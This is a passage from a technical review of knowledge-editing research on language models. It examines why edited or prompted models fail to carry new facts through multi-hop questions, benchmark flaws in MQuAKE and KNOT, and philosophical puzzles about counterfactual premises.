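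$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, so that the change disturbs them as little as possible. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$. Any other key $k'$ receives only a fraction of the change,

$$\frac{(C^{-1}k)^\top k'}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

and this can be close to zero. A question that brings the subject to the layer in a different form may therefore miss the edit.

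He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, measured how editing one fact in GPT-J affects its answers to two-hop questions, which combine two facts. Their prompt discouraged the model from writing out its steps. After they edited the first fact in layer 5, the model answered 92.5% of questions about that fact and 90.8% of questions about the second, but only 28.3% of the two-hop questions. When they edited the second fact instead, it answered 3.9% of the two-hop questions.

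One proposed cause is "hopping too late". Information passes through the layers in order, and the model must identify the bridge entity before it can look up facts about it. Suppose an edit puts "the Burj Khalifa is in Spain" in layer 5, and the model is asked which country has the tallest building. If it identifies that building as the Burj Khalifa only in layer 10, it has already passed the layer that holds the new fact. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* gives a similar explanation, that the second step draws on deeper layers, which the usual edits leave unchanged.

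He and colleagues wrote the same fact into six layers, which raised average two-hop accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%. But the share of neighbouring facts that remained intact after the edit fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the model's text became repetitive.

Every layer of a model can attend to the words of a sentence in the context, so the sentence isn't confined to one depth. This is a plausible reason for the prompt's advantage, and it doesn't depend on how far the model trusts documents over memory.

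### A program that follows the chain

The MQuAKE benchmark (Zhong and colleagues, 2023) consists of questions that depend on chains of two to four facts, with at least one fact changed in each chain. *K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "What is the headquarters location for the broadcaster of True Detective?" One edit changes the television series' broadcaster from HBO to ABC. Another moves ABC's headquarters from New York City to Los Angeles, so the answer after both edits is Los Angeles. The first edit alone would not have changed the answer, because HBO is also based in New York.

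The second edit makes the question usable but also brings back the copying problem, because "Los Angeles" is now in the list of edits. The problem is common. According to Markowitz and colleagues' count of edits per question, 1,065 of the 3,000 questions in the usual test set have every fact in the chain edited. For at least those questions, a model with the edits in its prompt can find the answer by picking the right name from a short list, which a model with edited weights doesn't have.

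Along with the benchmark, Zhong and colleagues proposed a method called MeLLo, which leaves the weights alone and keeps the edits as sentences in a searchable store. On the *True Detective* question it would run like this:

1. The model splits off the first simple question: "Who broadcasts *True Detective*?"
2. It answers from memory: "HBO".
3. A search program fetches the stored edit that best matches the simple question, which says that the broadcaster is ABC.
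4. The model judges whether the edit contradicts its answer. Here it does, so the answer becomes "ABC". If the edit were irrelevant, the model would keep its own answer.
5. The model asks the next simple question, about ABC's headquarters. Memory gives New York City, the store gives Los Angeles, and the chain is finished.

MeLLo turns one propagation problem into a series of explicit conflicts, which models handle well. Its results are weak evidence that a model carries a fact through to its consequences unaided, because the procedure tells the model when to take each step and shows it the relevant edit. The results still depend heavily on the model's ability, since it has to split the question correctly and judge whether an edit is relevant. In scores collected in *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024), MeLLo answered 20.3% of the questions with GPT-J and 68.7% with GPT-3 when the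 store held the edits for a single question. When the store held the edits for all 3,000 questions, GPT-3's score fell to 41.2%. MeLLo generally does better on recent true facts than on invented ones.

### Questions with wrong answers

Much of that fall may come from a flaw in the benchmark. Zhong and colleagues wrote the edits for each question separately, and some edits change the correct answers to other questions. One edit makes the actor Kamal Haasan a US citizen, while another question relies on his real citizenship. When both questions share a store, a method that correctly retrieves the edit is marked wrong on the second question. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that edits for other questions had made 998 of the 3,000 answers incorrect. If GPT-3 had kept its accuracy of 68.7% on the unaffected questions and been marked wrong on all the others, it would have scored about 46%, not far above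 the 41.2% it got.

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind MQuAKE, audited the benchmark more fully in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*. They found the same 998 cases and also 672 questions in which every available wording left out part of the chain. For example, "What religion is Albert Mohler associated with?" should have asked about the religion of Mohler's employer, so a model can answer the question as written and be marked wrong.

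They then compared scores before and after repairing the data, using Vicuna-7B and the edits for 1,000 questions. MeLLo's score rose from 14.4% to 14.6%, while that of GWalk, their own method, rose from 36.1% to 57.4%. A method that fails on sound questions gains little when faulty ones are repaired, so the faults mostly hid how well GWalk works. GWalk stores the edits as a graph of subjects and relations, and when it finds a matching edit, the program replaces the model's answer with the new value. Its score therefore measures question-splitting and search more than the model's use of new facts.

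The repairs don't make weight editing score well. It scores badly even when researchers apply one question's edits at a time, so that edits for other questions can't interfere. Zhong and colleagues used this kind of test in the original MQuAKE paper, where they reported GPT-J's collapse after ROME.

### Recalling the new facts and reasoning from them

Hua, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Propagation and Pitfalls*, offer a way to say what goes wrong. They assume that an edited model first retrieves the facts it needs and then reasons from them. Write $Q$ for the question, $F^*$ for the set of new facts, $A^*$ for the answer that follows from them, and $P'$ for the edited model's probabilities. Then

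$$P'(A^* \mid Q) = \underbrace{P'(F^* \mid Q)}_{\text{recall}} \cdot \underbrace{P'(A^* \mid Q, F^*)}_{\text{coherence}}$$

The right-hand side is only the part of the probability that comes from using the new facts, because a model can also guess which of two hockey teams has won more championships without recalling anything.

Their 5,037 questions ask a model to compare, rank, sort, count, add or subtract. One asks whether the Chicago Blackhawks or the Pittsburgh Penguins have won more Stanley Cups, after edits that swap the two teams' records. The researchers tested three sizes of Tülu and supplied the new facts in the prompt, by fine-tuning with QLoRA (an efficient technique), or with MEMIT. The table gives the share of questions on which a model switched from the old answer to the new one when it wrote out its reasoning, averaged over the six kinds of question.

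| | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 33 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the prompt | 31.3% | 44.7% | 54.8% |
| Fine-tuning (QLoRA) | 14.0% | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| MEMIT | 2.8% | 5.5% | not tested |

Fine-tuning failed mainly on recall. It made the new sentences more probable than the old ones, and the models still reasoned coherently. The 7-billion-parameter model's final answer followed from the facts in its response 81.4% of the time, compared with 87.4% before the edit, but those facts were seldom the new ones. Dividing 14.0 by 81.4 gives only a rough estimate of recall, about 17%, because Hua and colleagues measured coherence over all responses, not just those that recalled the new facts.

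MEMIT produced worse recall than fine-tuning, and it reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's coherence to 15.1%. A model that incoherent would get most questions wrong whatever facts it had.

When the facts are in the prompt, recall should be easy and most of the remaining errors should be errors of reasoning. The scores fit this prediction. The largest model answered 84.9% of the comparisons correctly but only 33.0% of the sorting questions and 35.1% of the subtractions, and larger models did better when the facts were in the prompt but not when they were in the weights. However, Hua and colleagues report recall and reasoning separately only for the fine-tuned and MEMIT-edited models. A model that ignores the number in its prompt and uses the one it remembers has also failed on recall, which is the failure the first view predicts. Measuring recall with the facts in the prompt would have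 helped a lot to settle the dispute.

### Worked examples in the prompt

If models fail because they reason poorly, showing them how to reason should help. Zhao and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, each with a new fact, a question, the intermediate steps and the answer. Vicuna-7B scored 20.6% on MQuAKE with the bare "Imagine that" prompt and 87.3% with the examples. Adding "Think step by step" without examples gave 20.0%, so the instruction to reason didn't help on its own.

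This is the most striking result in favour of the second view, but it has two problems. The worked examples came from MQuAKE itself, and Zhao and colleagues preferred those most similar to the question. The benchmark uses only 37 kinds of relation, so an example may well have shown the same chain that the question required. The examples also showed that the new fact takes precedence, as the annotators' answers did in the KNOT fine-tuning experiment.

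The results for GPT-J don't fit the theory well either. GPT-J is older and generally weaker than Vicuna, yet with the bare prompt it scored 67.2% on the same benchmark, more than three times Vicuna's score. On RippleEdits, Vicuna did better with the bare prompt, scoring 82.0% to GPT-J's 26.1%. GPT-J scored higher there after a MEMIT edit, at 50.2%. So putting a fact in the prompt doesn't always work better than editing the model's weights, and a model's general ability doesn't reliably predict when it will.

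### Has weight editing caught up?

Newer work has mostly confirmed that models do better with new information in the context than after ordinary fine-tuning or targeted edits. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that models often generalised better on reversals, syllogisms and combinations of facts when the whole training set was in the context than when they were fine-tuned on it. *New News* (2025) measured a gap between fine-tuning on a piece of news and providing it in the context, across a range of model sizes.

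The methods that narrow the gap tend to work out the consequences first and then train the model on them. In *New News*, the best method was to have the model write questions and answers about the news and then train on them. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trains on stories built around the new knowledge, and reports a clear drop in performance, especially on related questions, when isolated facts replace the stories.

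In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) do something similar with logical rules. They extract candidate rules from Wikidata, such as "a person's mother is the spouse of the person's father", and keep those that the language model judges to hold generally. Given the edit "Alice's father is Carol", the program asks the model who Carol's spouse is. If the answer is "Mary", the program writes both the original edit and "Alice's mother is Mary" into the weights. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, this raised logical generalization on RippleEdits from 18.6% to 58.7%. The success rate for the original edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, although an improved version of MEMIT avoided most of that loss. The model had evidently accepted the rule and could already supply the second fact, but a plain edit to the weights didn't combine them, which is much what the second view predicts.

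Weight editing has made smaller gains on longer chains. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a 9.4% relative improvement over the strongest earlier method, on 200 questions from a corrected version of MQuAKE. It measures only whether the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, which is easier than producing the new answer. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) still treats the gap between recalling an edit and reasoning with it as unsolved.

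New facts in the context can interfere with answers that should stay the same, since questions aren't marked in advance as needing an updated fact. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts* finds that the facts and examples retrieved for Zhao and colleagues' method can cause this interference. Later in-context methods address parts of this problem. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) separates planning the reasoning steps from inserting new facts, and *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) tests models with up to two irrelevant facts added for each necessary one.

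### Consequences that nobody listed

All these benchmarks test only the consequences their designers thought to list. RippleEdits uses 54 relations with hand-written rules and goes no further than two steps from the edit. Cohen and colleagues say it covers a small fraction of possible ripple effects. A method could learn the listed consequences and still fail on all the others. This may be true of ChainEdit, because Dong and colleagues looked for rules about the same relations that RippleEdits tests.

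Markowitz and colleagues tested whether their editing method, K-Edit, helps a model with consequences that the edits don't cover. K-Edit looks up facts connected to the new object in a database and writes two-step statements into the weights. After an edit that makes Rishi Sunak prime minister, for example, it adds "The spouse of the United Kingdom Prime Minister is Akshata Murty." K-Edit raised GPT-J's score on MQuAKE from 8.1% with MEMIT alone to 14.5%. When they removed the connections that the test questions used, the score was still 11.5%. That score is low, but it means about half of the gain came from consequences that the edits had not covered.

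This form of the objection applies less to in-context editing. A prompt that says only that ABC broadcasts *True Detective* doesn't list any consequences, so the model must work out whatever it infers. But the test questions help it do so. Hua and colleagues point out that MQuAKE's questions explicitly state which pieces of knowledge they require, and the phrase "the broadcaster of *True Detective*" directs the model to the changed fact, much as KNOT's spelled-out questions do. Good scores on such questions support the claim that a model can often work out a consequence when the question points to it, but they can't show that the model would find the same consequence by itself. In some cases, even the designers would struggle to say what the model should find. Dong and colleagues note that if an edit makes two people siblings, one of them may need a new father, but the edit doesn't specify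 which.

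## The view that models cannot tell when a new fact bears on the question

Before a model can reason from a new fact, it has to recognise that the fact matters to the question. The wording often makes this clear, as when a question about Messi's club follows a sentence about where Messi plays. The connection is less obvious when Yamin and colleagues ask which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The premise doesn't mention the tower, so a reader has to recall that the tower is in Paris to connect the premise to the question.

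On the third view, models can accept a new fact and can chain two facts, but they go wrong because they can't reliably tell which questions the new fact affects.

Yamin and colleagues describe the task as combining two abilities. *Contextual override* means setting aside the stored fact that the premise contradicts, here that Paris is in France. *Selective retrieval* means still using the stored facts that the answer needs, such as that the tower is in Paris. A model that fails to override answers "France", while one that drops all its stored facts in response to the premise can't connect the tower to Paris.

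### Two questions that look the same

The table restates three of Yamin and colleagues' examples.

| Premise | Question | Expected answer | Stored answer | Place named in the premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in Spain | What language do people speak in Paris? | Spanish | French | Spain |
| Paris is in Italy | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy | France | Italy |
| New York is in Canada | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | France | France | Canada |

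In the language example, the premise and the question both name Paris, so matching the words is enough to show that the premise matters. In both Eiffel Tower examples, a city has moved to another country, and the question doesn't mention the city. To tell the two apart, a model has to recall which city the tower is in.

A model that can't do this has no good policy. Suppose it repeats the premise's country on a share $q$ of such questions and otherwise answers from memory. It gets $q$ of the Italy-type questions right and $1-q$ of the Canada-type ones. On an equal mix, its accuracy is

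$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,q + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever the value of $q$. Trusting the text more only exchanges one kind of error for the other.

### Small networks that repeat the premise

Companies train their models further after pretraining, which could affect how the models treat strange premises. To rule this out, Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) from scratch on data about an invented world.

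The world is a random graph in which relations link entities, and every entity and relation has its own token. A single link is an *atomic fact*. Two links in a row give an *inferred fact*, equivalent to a two-hop question. The network was trained on all the atomic facts and some of the inferred ones until it could also deduce inferred facts that were not in its training data. It could therefore do latent reasoning over two links.

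Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on questions that came with a premise. Each premise altered one link, and the network had to answer as if the altered link belonged to the graph. A third of the premises changed the first hop (as with the language of Paris), a third changed the second hop (as with the tower in Italy), and a third had nothing to do with the question (as with New York). The fine-tuning questions started from only a fifth of the entities because fine-tuning data are usually much narrower than pretraining data.

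The network soon learned to repeat the entity named in the premise. When the premise changes the second hop, that entity is always the right answer, so accuracy on those questions rose quickly. Accuracy on questions with a changed first hop fell as fine-tuning went on. (The paper's text says the decline was on the second-hop questions, but the plot it refers to is for the first-hop ones.) Accuracy on questions with an irrelevant premise stayed low, even though they made up a third of the training examples. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the network learned to combine the premise with stored facts but not to recognise when the premise was relevant.

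Fine-tuning often makes a network forget some of what it learned earlier, so forgetting could have caused the failure. To check this, Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of network on another unfamiliar task, writing out the intermediate links of an ordinary two-hop question, and it reached 100% accuracy. This shows that a new format alone doesn't ruin the stored facts. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the control task removed the conflict and also let the network write down its steps, which makes a two-hop question easier. A better control would have kept the direct answers and used premises that agreed with the graph.

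The network did learn the task when Yamin and colleagues mixed examples with altered premises, covering 20% of the graph's links, into pretraining. Accuracy approached 100% even on the kind of question, out of three, that it handled worst. Marking the altered examples with a special token sped up learning but did not change the final performance. A transformer can therefore learn to judge whether a premise is relevant, and the difficulty lies in adding this ability after the model has learned the facts.

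*Better Think Thrice* (2026) argues that models struggle with counterfactual questions because their training covers mostly factual ones, an explanation that would fit here. But ordinary text contains plenty of fiction and speculation, so a large model has had far more practice with altered premises than the small network had before fine-tuning. The invented world is also much simpler than a retrieved document, which may contain dozens of irrelevant facts.

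### Four tests on GPT-4o and GPT-5

Yamin and colleagues tested released models on cause and effect. They told each model to assume that one event causes another, then asked a yes/no question about causation, so guessing would score 50%. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, with and without written-out reasoning, and GPT-5 (Thinking), which reasons before it answers. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 examples with explanations.

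| The premise... | Example premise | Example question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| reinforces memory | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain cause infrastructure damage? | 90% to 100% |
| adds to memory | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75%; about 90% after fine-tuning |
| contradicts memory | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | Near 50%; slightly better after fine-tuning |
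| is irrelevant | Eating fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High; nearly 100% for GPT-5 |

Yamin and colleagues suggest that the vegetable example is a mild contradiction, because a model has probably stored a weak expectation that rain doesn't affect what children eat.

The high scores are little evidence of how the models handle a premise. A model that ignored every premise would still know that heavy rain causes floods and damages infrastructure, so it would do well on both the reinforcing and the irrelevant questions. The scores do show that an unrelated sentence seldom led these models to a wrong answer.

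The low score with contradicting premises is poor evidence for the third view in particular. Excessive rain appears in both the premise and the question, so the wording shows that the premise is relevant. If a model still fails, the cause must be something other than an inability to recognize relevance. Joishy and colleagues also found that conflict with stored knowledge lowered scores on logic problems, where the text supplies the premises to reason from. The eleven models they tested averaged 72% when the problems agreed with stored knowledge and 58% when they contradicted it.

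The 50% score also doesn't look like the result of relying on memory alone, which would produce a score of zero if the stored answer were always wrong. Yamin and colleagues describe the responses as oscillating between stored facts and the premise. But models that always used memory could also score 50% if memory gave the expected answer half the time.

So the direct evidence that models misjudge relevance comes from the small networks. The closest confirmation in a released model comes from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, which did worse on questions with irrelevant premises after fine-tuning on counterfactual examples. The small network also did badly on such questions, but GPT-4o improved on them after the same kind of fine-tuning.

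### Too much trust in the text, or too little

The small networks relied too much on the premise, while Yamin and colleagues interpret their results to mean that the released models relied too much on memory. They attribute the difference to the training that companies add after pretraining, in which human or automated feedback rewards answers that agree with known facts. They didn't test this explanation, but they cite Goyal and colleagues (2025), who found that instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) can weaken reliance on the context.

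A simpler explanation is that the small networks had just been fine-tuned on examples where the premise mattered two times out of three, which would teach almost any model to use it. GPT-5 and the ordinary version of GPT-4o had no such fine-tuning.

Other researchers have found that released models rely too much on the text. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024), Cheng, Pan and colleagues first confirmed that each model had stored the facts it would need, then tested it with almost the same four kinds of context. When the context contradicted what the models had stored, few of them kept to the stored answer more than 10% of the time. The main exception was o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

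Cheng and colleagues' results for GPT-4o are hard to reconcile with those of Yamin and colleagues. On factual questions that GPT-4o could answer by itself, adding irrelevant documents led it to answer "unknown" 50% of the time, compared with 6% for o1. Helpful context also led to more "unknown" answers. GPT-4o gave them 36% of the time with no context, and 60% of the time with the missing fact supplied, on biology questions that required one fact from the context and one from memory. Cheng and colleagues also read 200 cases in which Llama 3.1-70B had answered correctly by itself but failed when given the extra fact. In 93.5% of them, it relied on the context and the answer choices, and even wrote that it lacked the necessary knowledge.

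The answer format probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues offered "unknown" as a choice, while Yamin and colleagues required a yes or no, which forces a model that finds nothing useful in the text to answer from memory. Instructions also had a large effect. When Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to state its own knowledge before answering, the share of "unknown" answers to questions with irrelevant documents fell to 0.5%.

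Cheng and colleagues suspect that each example used in training after pretraining can be answered from the context alone or from memory alone, so this training gives models no practice in combining the two. This theory is as speculative as the one about factual feedback. Rewarding known facts should make a model rely more on memory, whereas a lack of practice should make it bad at combining the two sources, whichever it relies on more. Testing the same model before and after each stage of training would help to decide between the theories.

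*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) describes a test in which altered medical evidence presented "toaster" as a treatment. The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish real treatments from non-medical words using the internal activations of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. After about six mentions, the classifier consistently placed "toaster" among the treatments. Random sentences from clinical trials didn't produce this shift. The researchers interpret the shift as a rapid loss of stored knowledge, but the model may just have been tracking how the passage used the word.

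### Do expanding deserts help cacti?

All these scores depend on someone's decision about the right answer. In the desert example, the expected reasoning is that rain causes deserts to expand and cacti grow in deserts, so rain promotes cactus growth. But deserts suit cacti because deserts are dry. A desert that expands because of excessive rain is puzzling, and its soil may well rot the cacti's roots.

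Philosophers have long known that adding a detail can overturn a conditional. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" may be true, but adding "in a room without oxygen" to the condition makes it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) treats this as a basic puzzle about such conditionals. The desert question has the same structure. Expanding deserts may ordinarily promote cactus growth, but the premise adds a cause that undermines the usual reason to expect it. "No" is therefore a defensible answer even for a model that accepts the premise.

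"Yes" is ambiguous as well. A model could give it without using the premise, on the grounds that rain makes plants grow.

The printed prompts suggest that there are more examples like this one. To produce contradicting premises, Yamin and colleagues had a language model generate the opposite of the effect a cause should have, such as "Obesity -> Weight Loss". If a chain continued from there to less strain on the knees, the question would be whether obesity reduces strain on the knees. Someone who has lost the weight is no longer obese, so it is unclear what the question means. The paper doesn't describe any human check of the generated items.

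The wording of the prompts is also a problem. The prompts use the word "logically" in the question of whether one event causes another, but few causal links follow from logic. The version without written-out reasoning also includes an invitation to extrapolate beyond the given context, which might lead the model to use the knowledge that the premise was supposed to replace. That invitation can't explain the whole failure, because accuracy was still near 50% in the version with written-out reasoning, which omits it.

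Fine-tuning normally teaches a model the conventions a test follows. It did so for the vegetable-type questions, where accuracy rose to about 90%, but it barely helped when the premise contradicted memory. That could be because overriding memory is very hard, or because the expected answers were too arbitrary to learn. The near-chance score is therefore weak evidence about reasoning until someone checks which questions have a clear answer.

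### Which other beliefs should stay?

The Eiffel Tower question seems much cleaner, but it has a version of the same problem. A model has stored three facts that fit together:

1. The Eiffel Tower is in Paris.
2. Paris is in France.
3. The Eiffel Tower is in France.

The premise that Paris is in Italy replaces the fact that Paris is in France. The other two facts, that the tower is in Paris and that it is in France, can no longer both be true, and logic doesn't determine which to drop. The tower could stay in Paris and so be in Italy, or stay in France and no longer be in Paris. Most people would choose Italy because of how they picture the change.

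The philosopher Nelson Goodman identified the general difficulty in 1947. To conclude that a match would have lit if struck, one has to keep some facts, such as the presence of oxygen, and drop others, such as the fact that the match never lit. Goodman proposed keeping the facts that are "cotenable" with the match being struck. The obvious definition of a cotenable fact, one that would still hold had the match been struck, is circular because it uses the kind of sentence it was supposed to explain.

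W. V. Quine doubted that a coherent theory of subjunctive conditionals was possible. *Was Quine right about subjunctive conditionals?* (Rieger, 2017) recounts his example of the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian or Verdi French? Robert Stalnaker, who developed one of the main theories of these conditionals, holds that neither answer is definitely true or false. On David Lewis's rival theory, both are false. Quine also imagined Julius Caesar commanding in a modern war. Caesar would use the atom bomb if we keep his ruthlessness but update his weapons, and catapults if we keep his weapons as well.

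Lewis's theory judges a conditional by the possible worlds most similar to ours in which its premise holds. He admitted that similarity depends on what people find important, but he proposed a default, which is roughly to avoid large violations of the laws of nature and then keep history exactly as it was for as long as possible. For Paris, this suggests a recent change, perhaps a treaty that gave the city to Italy last month. The Eiffel Tower would then stand in Italy, as Yamin and colleagues expect. But if a treaty had given Paris to Spain last month, Parisians would still speak French, and the expected answer to the language question is "Spanish". That answer makes sense only if the city has been Spanish for centuries, in which case the Eiffel Tower might not exist. So no single way of imagining the change fits both examples well.

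Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, show how the same difficulty affects attempts to update language models. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, nobody can say what probability it should then give to Obama being American. Nor is it clear whether, if the moon were made of cheese, the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. More ordinary updates have the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the new home could be in many places.

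Hase and colleagues add that two people can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they start with different beliefs. A surprising answer from a model may therefore reflect a bad update or an unusual starting point, and an experimenter can't tell which without checking what the model believed beforehand. The source of a claim also matters, and a bare statement that Seattle's Space Needle is in London gives no indication of who said it or why. Sometimes the best response is to reject such a statement.

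Researchers can avoid this problem by building an artificial world in which the right answer is known. Hase and colleagues trained a language model on sentences generated from Wikidata entries, with made-up dependencies between facts. For example, a person who studied at a particular school of architecture is likely, but not certain, to be an architect. A statistical model fitted to the same sentences gives the exact probability that each belief should have after an update. When Hase and colleagues edited the language model's weights, its probabilities consistently diverged from these targets. The right answer is also known in Yamin and colleagues' random-graph experiment, because the premise is stipulated to change only one link. The failure on irrelevant premises therefore can't be explained by disagreement over the right answer.

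Another way is to ask questions that have no single right answer. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six recent models 220 such questions, including what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.4 graded the answers on whether they stayed true to the premise and connected causes to effects. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 65 out of 100. Among answers that scored below 60, 15% to 39% drifted from the premise, depending on the model, and 49% to 70% had gaps in their causal reasoning. Each question is about its premise, so a model doesn't have to discover that the premise is relevant. The results suggest that even then, models have more trouble working out the consequences than keeping to the premise.

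Unlike these suppositions, a retrieved document makes a claim about the actual world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the assassination of John F. Kennedy. If we learn that Lee Harvey Oswald didn't kill him, we should conclude that someone else did, because we still know that Kennedy was shot. If we merely suppose that Oswald hadn't killed him, we should conclude that Kennedy would have survived that day, assuming Oswald acted alone. The same change to one fact therefore leads to different conclusions depending on whether we learn it or imagine it. There is good reason to doubt a retrieved document that places Paris in Italy, whereas one reporting that Messi has joined Inter Miami describes a real event, and anyone can look up its consequences, such as the league he now plays in.

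## Is the conflict to blame, or the extra reasoning step?

Models' errors on KNOT could come from the conflict or from the extra reasoning step. To tell which, an experimenter needs questions that require the same reasoning steps but involve no conflict.

### Three documents for one question

The obvious comparison is a document that agrees with memory, but it isn't enough by itself. If the document says that Messi plays for Barcelona and the model has stored the same, it can answer "La Liga" without chaining anything, or even without reading. The score will be too high to serve as a baseline. A document about someone the model has never heard of leaves it no answer to fall back on:

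| Document | Question | Right answer | What memory offers directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messi plays for Barcelona | Which league does Messi's club play in? | La Liga | La Liga |
| Messi plays for Inter Miami | Which league does Messi's club play in? | Major League Soccer | La Liga |
| Tomas Verell (invented) plays for Inter Miami | Which league does Verell's club play in? | Major League Soccer | Nothing |

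The invented entity has to be the player, because the model couldn't recall a league for an invented club. The second and third documents name the same club, so both questions need the same second fact, that club's league. The main difference between the questions is whether the model has stored a club for the player.

Let $E$ be a model's accuracy when it only has to extract the new club, $N$ its accuracy on the league question for the invented player, and $C$ its accuracy when the document contradicts memory. Then

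$$E - C = (E - N) + (N - C)$$

The first bracket is the cost of the extra step, including cases where the model doesn't know the second fact. The second is the cost of the conflict. (A model might also decline to discuss a stranger, which would make the step look harder than it is.)

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) uses a related design. Its tests plant a sentence about a character in a long text and ask a question that also requires some general knowledge. In one version, a second planted sentence states that knowledge correctly, for example that cappuccino contains steamed milk. In another, the second sentence contradicts general knowledge, for example by stating that black coffee contains steamed milk or that falafel contains minced lamb. This compares agreement with contradiction on a two-step question. But the text supplies both facts, so the model doesn't have to override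 one stored fact while recalling another.

### What KNOT's own figures allow

LLaMA-2-70B-Chat's score on spelled-out questions needs no conflict to explain it. The model extracted the new fact 94.9% of the time. If it then knew the second fact 62% of the time, its accuracy would be

$$0.949 \times 0.62 \approx 0.59$$

and it actually scored 58.5%. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how often the model knew the second fact, so nothing in the accuracy figures rules this out.

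The wrong answers are harder to explain by the extra reasoning step. On spelled-out questions, the model was wrong 41.5% of the time, and stored answers made up 13.4 of those percentage points, or about a third. On hidden-path questions, it was wrong 61.8% of the time, and stored answers made up 28.2 points, a little under half. A model that accepts the move to Inter Miami but can't recall the club's league might guess or decline to answer, but there would be no particular reason for it to answer "La Liga".

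A tendency to guess well-known names also doesn't explain why the models gave the stored answers instead of the right ones, because the two were about equally prominent. In the ranking that Liu and colleagues used to measure prominence, the right answers to spelled-out questions were on average in the top 0.19% of entries, and the stored answers were in the top 0.18%.

But the conflict can't have produced these errors by itself either. The stored answer almost never came up on extraction questions, where the conflict was just as sharp. It takes both a contradicted memory and a further reasoning step to produce it. How much of the drop in score is due to the conflict depends on what the score on questions with that further step would have been without it. The table calculates this missing score, $N$, under three assumptions, supposing that the conflict causes no errors other than stored answers.

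| Without a conflict, the questions that drew a stored answer would have been... | Spelled-out | Hidden-path |
|---|---|---|
| wrong every time | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| right as often as the rest | 67.6% | 53.3% |
| right every time | 71.9% | 66.5% |

The middle row seems the most natural guess. There, the conflict lowers scores by about 9 points on spelled-out questions and 15 on hidden-path ones, while the extra reasoning steps lower them by 27 and 42. In the bottom row, the conflict gets as large a share of the drop as this method allows, but the extra step still accounts for more of it on spelled-out questions, 23 points against 13. On hidden-path questions, each accounts for 28 points.

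The assumption behind the table could be wrong. A model choosing between two conflicting clubs might hedge or refuse to answer, and KNOT would count that response under "neither". If many of the remaining errors arose this way, the conflict would be causing more errors than the table shows.

### Two steps with nothing to contradict

Models fail at two-step questions quite often when no document is involved. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, a different team from the one behind KNOT, sorted MQuAKE's original questions by whether GPT-J and Llama-3-8B could answer the question and each single fact it depends on. Their counts give the share of questions that a model answered correctly when it knew every single fact:

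| Steps in the question | GPT-J | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 44% | 59% |
| Three | 27% | 41% |
| Four | 19% | 41% |

Llama-3-8B failed on two questions in five although it had both facts and nothing contradicted them. It had to reason latently, without writing out any steps, whereas the KNOT models could write some analysis first, so its failure rate doesn't apply directly to them. But the result shows that $N$ can fall well below 100% even when the model has the second fact.

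The effect is more extreme in models trained from the start on invented people. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tests questions such as the birthday of a person's friend, where the friend is one of 100,000 individuals. For people held out of the two-step training, the baseline models answered single-fact questions with 97% accuracy, but in most settings they rarely combined two facts, even when they got both right separately.

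The kind of mistake matters as much as the number of mistakes. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) gave Llama-2-7B prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the answer is Leopold. They compared how the model ranked three candidates in 568 such cases. The right answer came first in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity (here Maria, the mother) in 42.4%, and the answer to a shortened question (here Constanze, Mozart's own wife) in 5.3%.

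In the football example, the bridge entity is the new club, Inter Miami. A model that fails as Llama-2-7B did would answer "Inter Miami" when asked for the league, which looks exactly like copying from the document. We should therefore expect copied answers if the extra step is to blame, and stored answers if the conflict is. Splitting KNOT's "neither" column into copied answers and everything else would take little work, and would show how many of those answers look like this known failure.

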